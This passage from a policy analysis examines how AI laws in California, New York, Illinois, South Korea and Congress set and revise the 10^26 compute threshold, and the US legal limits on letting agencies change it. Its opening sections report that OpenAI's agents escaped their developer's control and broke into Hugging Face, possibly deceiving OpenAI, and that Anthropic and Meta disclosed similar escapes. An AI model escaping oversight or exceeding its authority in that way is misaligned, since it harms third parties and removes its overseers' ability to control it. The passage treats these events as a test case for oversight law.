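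The agents did escape their developer's control, but there is no report that they injured anyone. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth kind is open to argument. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and a hacking test arguably isn't designed to do that. But somebody would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

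It is unclear whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the models, because outsiders have only rough estimates of how much compute OpenAI uses. Even if the models had taken 10^27 operations to train, putting them above the threshold, OpenAI would have had no incident to report. The act only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so if training had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if people had died.

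The July 2025 version would probably have required a report. Its definition of an incident included a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which could cover the cost of a break-in. It also applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, so if OpenAI had trained any model above 10^26, the bill would have covered whichever model did the hacking. Legislators narrowed both provisions in the same September amendments that removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower law over SB 1047.

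Keeping the Attorney General's power would not have solved this problem. That power covered the definition of a large developer, and the department's recommendations cover three definitions of models and developers. Neither covers the definition of an incident, which was the first part of the law to prove out of date. That definition sets SB 53's second trigger, the harm that must occur before a company has to tell the state, and no official has a regular duty to review it.

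### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and those had not triggered the law either.

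OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that took over its own developer's computers and went no further, because no third party would be involved. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security.

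The request to cover models in training is partly a clarification. A company already becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations might not count yet.

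OpenAI's proposal also shows how much influence a regulated firm can have when a legislature has to revise a definition. OpenAI knew more than anyone about what its agents had done, and it offered wording that closely fitted that event. Legislators would do better to start from the range of incidents they want reported. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which suggests a broader definition than OpenAI's.

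### Newsom's order and the November report

On 18 September, without waiting for the Department of Technology, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he wanted proposals for outside evaluation of models, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. He also asked how to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

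The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, two months after the order. The yearly review of the definitions will have taken a year from the date the law took effect. The governor, under public pressure, got much broader recommendations in a sixth of the time, but like the department, he could not put them into force by himself.

Several recommendations respond directly to the July break-in. The report calls for independent testing throughout training, development and release, and for companies to report more kinds of incidents. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and could cap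 recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors.

The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". It proposes no replacement for the 10^26 threshold or the $500 million test. Read literally, "all" would include a two-person firm that adapts an open model to sort invoices. A bill would need a narrower definition, or standards modest enough for a firm of that size to meet.

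The shutdown power would move California further from numerical triggers. An official would have to decide that a particular model was dangerous enough to stop. This is closer to the Commission's power of designation than to anything in SB 53, but the consequences would be much heavier. Relying on an official's judgment may be the right choice for emergencies, since no legislator could have written a number in 2025 that identified the agents of July 2026. But in place of a threshold, the bill would have to specify what counts as an emergency, what evidence the official needs and how a company can appeal.

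The report would also have the state license auditors to check companies' claims, and consider assigning them to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies keep working with them. If independent auditors already had access to training records, legislators could have them confirm each model's compute total, which would give the Department of Technology better figures for its next review.

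California could still act in the meantime. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in the same week the report came out. The lawsuit may establish who is responsible for the damage, but it can't replace an incident report, which is meant to give officials information quickly enough for them to respond.

### What can happen in 2027

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January and has promised to start work with the Legislature that month on carrying out the November recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). He has singled out incident reporting and shutdown authority, and he calls for "verification, not pinky promises" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). These statements do not commit him to changing the threshold.

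California bills usually take effect the following January, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A bill with an urgency clause can take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote. Without that clause, a new threshold that the department recommends by 1 January 2027 would apply from 1 January 2028 at the earliest, 19 months after the department stopped taking public submissions. At the rates estimated earlier, the largest training runs would grow about fivefold in the year between the recommendation and the new law, and the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of three to ten.

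A regulation by the Attorney General could have avoided most of that final year. How much the difference matters depends on the legislature. California's has passed more AI bills than any other state's, so a yearly recommendation is more likely to become law there than in a state that rarely legislates on AI. Each bill also gives companies another opportunity to bargain, as they did successfully in September 2025.

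Legislators may take up the November proposals before the department's definitions, because a shutdown power attracts more public attention than a compute threshold. They would then have to decide whom the new duties cover, most easily by borrowing the definitions already in SB 53. Whether a model faces much heavier regulation in 2028 could then depend on a threshold that Biden's drafters chose in 2023 as a stopgap.

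## New York, Illinois and Congress: one number copied into many laws

California's 10^26 threshold also appears in the laws of New York and Illinois and in most of the federal bills on frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to Biden's executive order. A shared number lets a company work out only once whether these laws apply to it. But each law states the number separately, so changing it in one doesn't change it in the others.

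### How New York and Illinois came to match California

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the act originally had a $100 million floor for the cost of training compute and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording.

Removing the cost floor widened the act. If computing had halved in price since 2023, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $75 million, which is below the original floor, but the model would still exceed the remaining compute threshold. Removing the provision on distillation narrowed the act, because a small model that has learned most of what a large one can do is now covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. That provision had dealt with a known weakness of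 training compute as a measure. The new definition has the advantage that companies already knew it.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as one of three state frontier AI laws that are in force or awaiting their start dates.

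The duties differ more than the definitions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Illinois requires outside audits, which California and New York leave optional. Raising the threshold in Illinois would therefore free some companies from an audit, while in California it would mostly spare them paperwork.

Each state's legislature can amend its own definition, but the change does not carry over to other states. New York copied California's wording, so if California moved to 10^25, New York's definition would still use 10^26. California's Department of Technology sends its yearly recommendations to California's Legislature, and legislators in New York and Illinois can ignore them.

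### A Korean decree with the same number

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by presidential decree rather than in the statute. The government can therefore raise or lower the threshold without the National Assembly's approval, once the cabinet has considered the change.

The decree set the threshold at 10^26, the number Biden's drafters had used as a stopgap, though Korean officials could have chosen another. They may have thought it was the right number, or they may have wanted to spare companies a different test in each country. Making a number easy for officials to change does not guarantee that they will form an independent view of what it should be.

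Each new copy also makes the number look better supported. SB 53 directs California's department to consider thresholds in international standards and to align with federal definitions where it can. A federal draft from June 2026 would similarly have officials consider widely accepted national and international standards. Officials who follow these instructions will find 10^26 almost everywhere. Much of this repetition is copying, though it looks like agreement among experts. The Center for Data Innovation thinks the definitions have no strong technical basis.

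### One state can lower the threshold, but raising it takes all of them

Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations. A company releasing a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have to publish basic facts about it, which people in New York and Illinois could also read. Officials in those states would not receive the company's incident reports, but the law's publication requirement would in effect apply nationwide.

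If California instead raised its threshold to 10^27, a company with a model at 5 × 10^26 would still have duties in New York and Illinois. The company would save little until those states raised their thresholds too.

Suppose each of the three legislatures independently has an even chance of changing its threshold in a given year. If all three are considering lowering it, the chance that at least one does is 7 in 8, but if all three are considering raising it, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 8.

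In practice, legislatures watch each other, and New York has already given up two differences to match California. If a state changed the number alone, companies would object that it was breaking up a uniform rule. The copied number is therefore likely to stay the same for some time. Unless Congress steps in, the first change to take effect will probably be a reduction.

### Four federal update clauses

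Four federal bills all start from 10^26 but give different people the power to change it.

| Bill | Who proposes or makes the change | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Secretary of Commerce recommends, at least every two years | Congress passes a new law |
| Energy Department oversight bill | Secretary of Energy proposes a new definition | Congress approves it by joint resolution |
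| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends, yearly from 2028 | Congress passes a new law |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues a regulation | At least 180 days pass after publication |

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) would base the recommended changes on dangerous capabilities. A more direct measure of danger could eventually replace the compute threshold, but only if Congress acted on the recommendations.

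Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Energy Department's version, in which the Secretary's proposal would fail unless Congress passed a joint resolution. A joint resolution needs a vote in both houses and normally the president's signature, so it is almost as hard to pass as an ordinary law. A new European threshold, by contrast, takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

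The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, follows SB 53 closely. A federal center would recommend updates to the same three definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft sets a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". A developer with revenue of $50 million or less would have no duties as a frontier developer, however large its model.

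The draft's transparency duties would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft had become law on 1 July 2027, Congress would have received recommendations at the start of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and the duties would have ended in July 2030. An expiry date gives Congress a reason to read the recommendations, but it also lets opponents end the duties just by preventing a renewal vote.

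### A threshold that officials can only raise

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives seven weeks after the date on their draft. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill grew out of the same project. But the update clause had changed from a recommendation to a regulation, the reverse of the change to California's SB 53.

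The bill has three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only developers in the top tier must undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, which is the bill's heaviest duty.

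The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold and the money thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons.

This sits badly with the purpose the bill gives for the power. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking account of better algorithms. That is a test of danger, unlike the frontier test in SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations at the bill's enactment could be matched two years later with:

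10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

If the first review found dangerous models below the threshold, the Under Secretary could publish the finding but could not lower the threshold to cover them. It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase, since the clause grants only a power to "increase" the threshold. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse, but this clause makes it hard to correct a threshold that is set too high.

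The restriction is reasonable in that companies would know no official could extend the law to them without a vote in Congress, which matters to a small firm deciding whether to train a larger model. An upward-only power is mostly harmless for the money thresholds, because inflation pushes more companies over a fixed sum each year. The case is much weaker for compute, because a threshold meant to cover dangerous models needs to fall as algorithms improve. Congress could keep the restriction for money and let officials move the compute threshold in either direction.

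The bill addresses distillation in one provision, which would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would also cover later models of any size trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not stop an unrelated company that had distilled the same model.

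### Anthropic's 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended combining a lower compute threshold with a financial test. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train.

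The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Congressional offices were therefore working from a definition written by one of the companies it would cover.

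David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected to the threshold. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks has a point about tests based on compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations cost roughly $10 million at 2023 prices, and many start-ups can raise that much. The financial test in Anthropic's framework would exclude most of them, since few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on research. Those that do are hardly small businesses. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, Anthropic's test would apply to a company that had raised billions and sold nothing, provided it spent enough.

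The objection is more serious for companies that adapt other people's models. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts a model's original training run toward the compute total for any modified version. Suppose Congress combined this rule with a threshold of 10^25, which Meta's Llama 3.1 exceeds. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 would then count as a frontier developer, even if it had never trained a large model. As software companies add AI to their products, more of their revenue may count as AI revenue, and many could meet both conditions, which is close to what Sacks predicted.

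Congress could fix this without raising the threshold by exempting small modifications, as the EU does. A cutoff lower than the EU's one third would still exempt most ordinary adaptations. Leaving the threshold at 10^26 would only postpone the problem until companies routinely adapt open models trained with that much compute.

Anthropic has answered the charge that it is targeting smaller rivals by saying that a lower threshold would newly cover more of its own models. This fits its disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, and is good evidence that the company isn't trying to exempt itself. But it doesn't show that the burden would be equal, because Anthropic already has a compliance staff and a published safety framework. Adding another Claude model costs it much less than a first safety framework would cost a newcomer.

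Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft had the lower threshold of the two bills, but a threshold determines only how many models a law covers. Legislators can easily trade strong duties for wide coverage, or the reverse.

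Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Who could correct a federal number

In November 2025, the advocacy group ARI argued that SB 53's yearly report would not work in a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive standalone bills a year, so it can plausibly act on a recommendation, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when members generally agree on the change. ARI therefore wanted to let a federal agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what safety frameworks must contain and which incidents companies must report.

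The FRONTIER Act would meet this demand in part. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, but could change coverage only by raising thresholds. The bill's rulemaking section provides for the format and procedure of incident reports but not for changes to the definition of an incident, which was the first part of SB 53 to go out of date.

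ARI's argument matters more if the federal law also preempts state laws, meaning it prevents states from making or enforcing their own. States could not then cover models that an outdated federal threshold missed, and would have to wait for Congress to update it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets. The clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

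The clause bars states from requiring some incident reports that the bill itself does not require. Suppose a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then lost control of it. Federal law would not require a report because the model is below the threshold, and a state could not require one through a law aimed at AI developers because the clause covers incidents involving any "AI model". If the Under Secretary later raised the threshold to 10^27, federal law would also stop requiring reports for models between the old and new thresholds, and states could not replace that requirement.

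The clause's effect on transparency and audit rules is less certain, because there it refers to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. A state could argue that it remains free to regulate smaller models, while a company could argue that Congress meant to settle the whole subject, and a court would have to decide.

Preemption would strengthen at least one rule, on incident reporting, for models above the 10^26 threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in if the models involved were above the threshold, while SB 53 did not require one.

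The risk grows as training becomes more efficient. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2027, and it stayed there for five years while efficiency tripled each year, matching the abilities of a 2027 model trained at the threshold would take only about 4 × 10^23 operations. Small companies could afford many such training runs. The federal law would not cover their models, and it could stop states from asking for incident reports.

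The Center for Data Innovation proposes instead that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a dynamic definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would avoid the one-way power in the FRONTIER Act, and a single national definition would keep state definitions from diverging. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a similar advantage in letting Congress set a clear definition and an agency refine it, though such a power has constitutional limits.

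The proposal depends heavily on one office doing difficult work on time. The European Commission has a similar power over its compute threshold and has not used it. The federal center would also have to choose capability tests that companies understand better than it does. The Center for Data Innovation wants to keep the category small, so the definition might drop an older model that was still dangerous. That gap would be tolerable if states could regulate the model, but broad preemption could leave it with no specific rules.

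Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reached a similar judgement about the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written.

The simplest fix would be to preempt state laws only for models that the federal law covers. Companies would object that this exposes small developers, who can least afford it, to fifty different laws. The objection has some force, although the three states that have acted so far chose the same definition. Congress could instead make preemption conditional on the review, so that states regained their powers if the agency missed its two-year deadline. Companies that want a single national rule, and have influence in Washington, would then have a reason to press for the review, though that would not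 guarantee a good threshold.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a rival bipartisan bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Semafor reported in September that companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the Senate bill's text, which the public had not seen.

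Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, its supporters would have to reintroduce it, and could then rewrite both the upward-only power and the preemption clause.

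## Legal limits on letting agencies revise a definition

If Congress or a state legislature lets an agency change a threshold, a newly covered company may well sue. It could argue that only the legislature may decide whom a law covers, that the agency misread its instructions, or that the change came too late to be fair. The first argument has usually failed in American courts. Whether the other two succeed depends heavily on the wording of the statute.

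### Two tariffs

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anybody else. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court held that Congress doesn't break this rule by passing a law that applies only once an official finds a fact, even though the finding determines whether anyone has to obey the law.

The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the United States duty-free. If the President found that a country exporting these goods charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend free entry for that country, and its goods then faced rates Congress had already set in the act. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the law and the President only had to determine whether the condition was met. He had little discretion beyond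 choosing how long a suspension lasted.

This was a generous description, since deciding whether a duty is "unreasonable" takes judgement. A capability trigger is closer to the 1890 tariff because it also takes judgement. A compute trigger is easier to defend, because checking whether a company has used more than 10^26 operations only requires counting.

In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and allowed the President to change the number itself. Under the Tariff Act of 1922, he had to adjust a duty if it no longer equalled the difference between American and foreign production costs. The Tariff Commission had to investigate first and hear from interested parties. The President could raise or lower a rate by at most 50%, and the change took effect after 30 days. In 1924 Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents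 a pound to six, the most the act allowed, and an importer sued over the increase.

The importer lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress may delegate such a decision if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. He also accepted that Congress may let an official decide when a law takes effect if the right time depends on future conditions.

*Field* therefore supports triggers, and *Hampton* supports update clauses. In *Hampton*, Congress also specified that the competitive position of American producers should stay constant as tariff rates changed. An AI statute could similarly require an agency to keep covering models above a fixed level of ability. An instruction to update a threshold "as needed", like the one in Biden's order, gives much less guidance.

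### How much guidance is enough

The Supreme Court has so far required Congress to give very little guidance when it delegates power, and the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* calls this nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes for giving too little guidance only twice, both times in 1935. One gave the President no criterion for deciding when to ban shipments of petroleum products, and the other gave him almost no standards for approving codes of conduct for whole industries.

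The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the latest major test. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contribution rate every quarter, and the rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2% of projected revenue. The statute states no maximum rate and requires only that contributions be "sufficient". Six justices upheld the statute, reasoning that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, since an amount far above what the programs need would be excessive.

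In FCC v. Consumers' Research, the challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on how much the FCC could raise for universal service. The majority replied that a limit of $5 trillion would satisfy them and still leave the FCC free to do almost anything. By the same reasoning, letting an agency choose any compute threshold between 10^23 and 10^29 operations would do little to constrain it, and the criteria it must use to choose matter more than the range.

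The statute also describes the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC redefines as technology changes. The majority thought this almost unavoidable, because a law that promised a landline in every home would have become obsolete. The FCC could still fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. This is a helpful precedent for an AI law that fixes the criteria and lets an agency change the number.

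The Court requires Congress to give more guidance for powers that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical definitions, such as what counts as a "country elevator" for grain. A company could argue that AI therefore requires more guidance than a telephone subsidy, because it matters far more to the economy. But a threshold that only determines who publishes safety reports is closer to the definition of a country elevator. If crossing it meant that a company needed a licence, Congress would be wise to write fuller criteria.

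Three justices dissented, and a future Court could tighten the doctrine. LawAI describes one stricter version, proposed by Justice Neil Gorsuch in 2019, that would require Congress to make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A statute that chose a level of ability and left an agency to work out the matching number of operations might be valid even under that version. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that the Court's interest in reviving the doctrine is fading because newer rules about interpreting statutes address the same concern.

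*Consumers' Research* also upheld the FCC's use of a private company to prepare the figures behind its rate, because the FCC makes the final decision. In 1936, by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. An industry group could therefore propose a threshold for frontier AI, provided that the agency itself decided whether to adopt it. The majority did not object if an agency nearly always agreed with its private adviser. That makes such an arrangement easier to defend in court, but companies could still end up choosing the threshold in practice.

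### What *Loper Bright* changed

*Chevron* deference, a rule dating from 1984, required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive.

LawAI illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. In 2010 the Energy Department issued a rule defining a "small electric motor" as one with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. Today a court would probably choose whichever of the two definitions better fit the statute.

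The opinion in *Loper Bright* accepts that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. One of the opinion's examples is a labour law exempting certain home companions "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) report that some readers soon noticed that two key paragraphs leave agencies more discretion than the rest of the opinion suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* adds that courts will still review an agency's delegated policy choices leniently.

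Two invented clauses show the difference. The first is exposed:

> "Frontier model" means a general-purpose model whose capabilities are among the most advanced. The Secretary shall administer this Act.

The second should survive:

> "Frontier model" means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than another quantity the Secretary sets by regulation. The Secretary shall review the quantity each year and raise or lower it as necessary to cover models that can substantially help cause mass casualties.

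Suppose the Secretary adopts a threshold of 10^25 operations under each clause, and the developer of an older model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations sues. Under the first clause, the court would decide for itself whether the model was among the most advanced, and the developer would probably win. Under the second, the developer would have to show that the Secretary had skipped a required step, ignored important evidence or chosen a threshold unrelated to mass casualties.

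The second clause still has a gap because it lets the Secretary choose the number but not decide which operations count as training. If the Secretary counted the operations another model used to generate training data, a company could ask a court to reject that reading. In the earlier Llama example, including those operations made the total eighteen times larger.

In *Iowa v. Wright* (2025), a federal appeals court threw out an Energy Department rule that changed a factor for counting electric vehicles toward fuel economy standards. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, reports that the court found part of the calculation went beyond the department's authority and cited *Loper Bright* repeatedly. Congress should therefore delegate authority over the counting rules as well as the threshold. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because the cases and statutes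 cited in *Loper Bright* offer less guidance on delegation than lawyers had hoped, according to another Notice & Comment article.

### Major questions

A power to change only the compute threshold may be too narrow if training compute stops being a useful measure. But a broader power raises a problem under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, when it rejected a federal rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. Courts presume that Congress has not given an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless the statute clearly grants it. According to a LawAI blog post, a definition of "frontier AI" could plausibly count as such a matter in some settings.

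LawAI imagines a licensing law that lets an agency define the technical conditions for coverage and update them as needed. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after somebody invents a powerful kind of model that takes little compute. A sceptical court might decide that Congress had never clearly authorized a licensing system based on such a test, even though the law's wording was broad enough to include it.

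This objection is much weaker when the statute describes the change. If Congress has told an agency to raise or lower a compute threshold, the agency has clear authority to move it from 10^26 to 10^25. Congress could also state that the agency may replace the compute threshold with a capability test, even if the test covers many more companies. A drafter could easily add that sentence, but opponents would then see how far the law could expand.

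In his *Consumers' Research* opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court had not applied the nondelegation doctrine to national security or foreign policy. An agency might argue that a rule about AI and biological weapons falls within this exception. But Congress should not rely on the exception, because a rule that regulates American software companies also looks domestic.

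### Procedure, and Congress's power to disapprove

Even a lawful change can be slow, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and publish a final rule. LawAI estimates that this takes several months to several years, followed by another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold calculated at the start of a two-year process would be nine times too high by the end.

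Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for instance, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule on selling advanced chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the procedure in the statute, which is more reliable than counting on a court to agree later that there was an emergency.

Congress can cancel an agency's revised definition under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both houses disapprove a new rule by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The president can veto the resolution, and presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' work, so Congress has mostly used the act just after a change of president. A threshold is therefore most vulnerable when an agency adopts it late in a presidential term.

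Disapproval could also keep an agency from revising a threshold later. The agency may not issue another rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law, and the act doesn't define that phrase. If Congress disapproved a change from 10^26 to 10^25, the agency wouldn't know whether it could try 3 × 10^25.

Congress could not copy the European procedure, in which either Parliament or the Council can block a change. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress acting alone cannot cancel an executive decision. The Energy Department bill avoids this problem because each new definition would need a joint resolution.

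### California and other people's definitions

State law, not federal nondelegation law, determines whether a state legislature may delegate its powers. California's leading case is the state Supreme Court's *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Residents of Alhambra, a small city beside Los Angeles, proposed an ordinance guaranteeing local firefighters at least the average pay of firefighters in the City and County of Los Angeles. Alhambra's council refused to put the ordinance to a vote, arguing that it would let Los Angeles officials make Alhambra's law.

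The court disagreed, reasoning that choosing to match Los Angeles was the fundamental decision and that calculating each year's average only carried it out. Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters, so it had no reason to inflate the figure. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* summarizes the test as requiring the legislature to make the fundamental policy decisions and provide adequate standards and safeguards. The rulemaking power that legislators removed from SB 53 would probably have met this test, since the bill specified which developers the Attorney General had to leave out.

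*Kugler* also supports the case for indexing, because the court compared the pay formula to one based on the cost of living. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would express a clear policy, but it would lack a safeguard that Alhambra's pay formula had. Whoever set the figure there had little reason to inflate it, while a leading AI company might benefit from doing so.

Adopting another body's definition is riskier. New York or Illinois could have tried to avoid the problem of copied numbers by defining a frontier model as whatever California's law says at the time. But in *Kugler*, the Supreme Court of California distinguished the pay formula from an earlier case about adopting another state's future statute. The decision therefore does not settle whether California itself could adopt another state's future definition, and other states have their own tests.

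Two of the seven California justices dissented, objecting that Los Angeles officials had no responsibility to Alhambra's voters or taxpayers. This objection is stronger for AI definitions. If Congress raised a federal threshold to spare start-ups from expensive audits, a state law tied to that threshold would also stop requiring incident reports from those companies, even though reporting costs much less. If an industry body wrote the definition, the companies it covered could help narrow it.

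A state can avoid most of the legal risk by adopting a definition as it stands on a particular date, but it then has to legislate again to adopt later changes. It could instead let a state agency adopt each outside change after checking that it suits the state's law. SB 53 is more cautious still, because it provides only for a recommendation.

### Is 10^25 an essential element?

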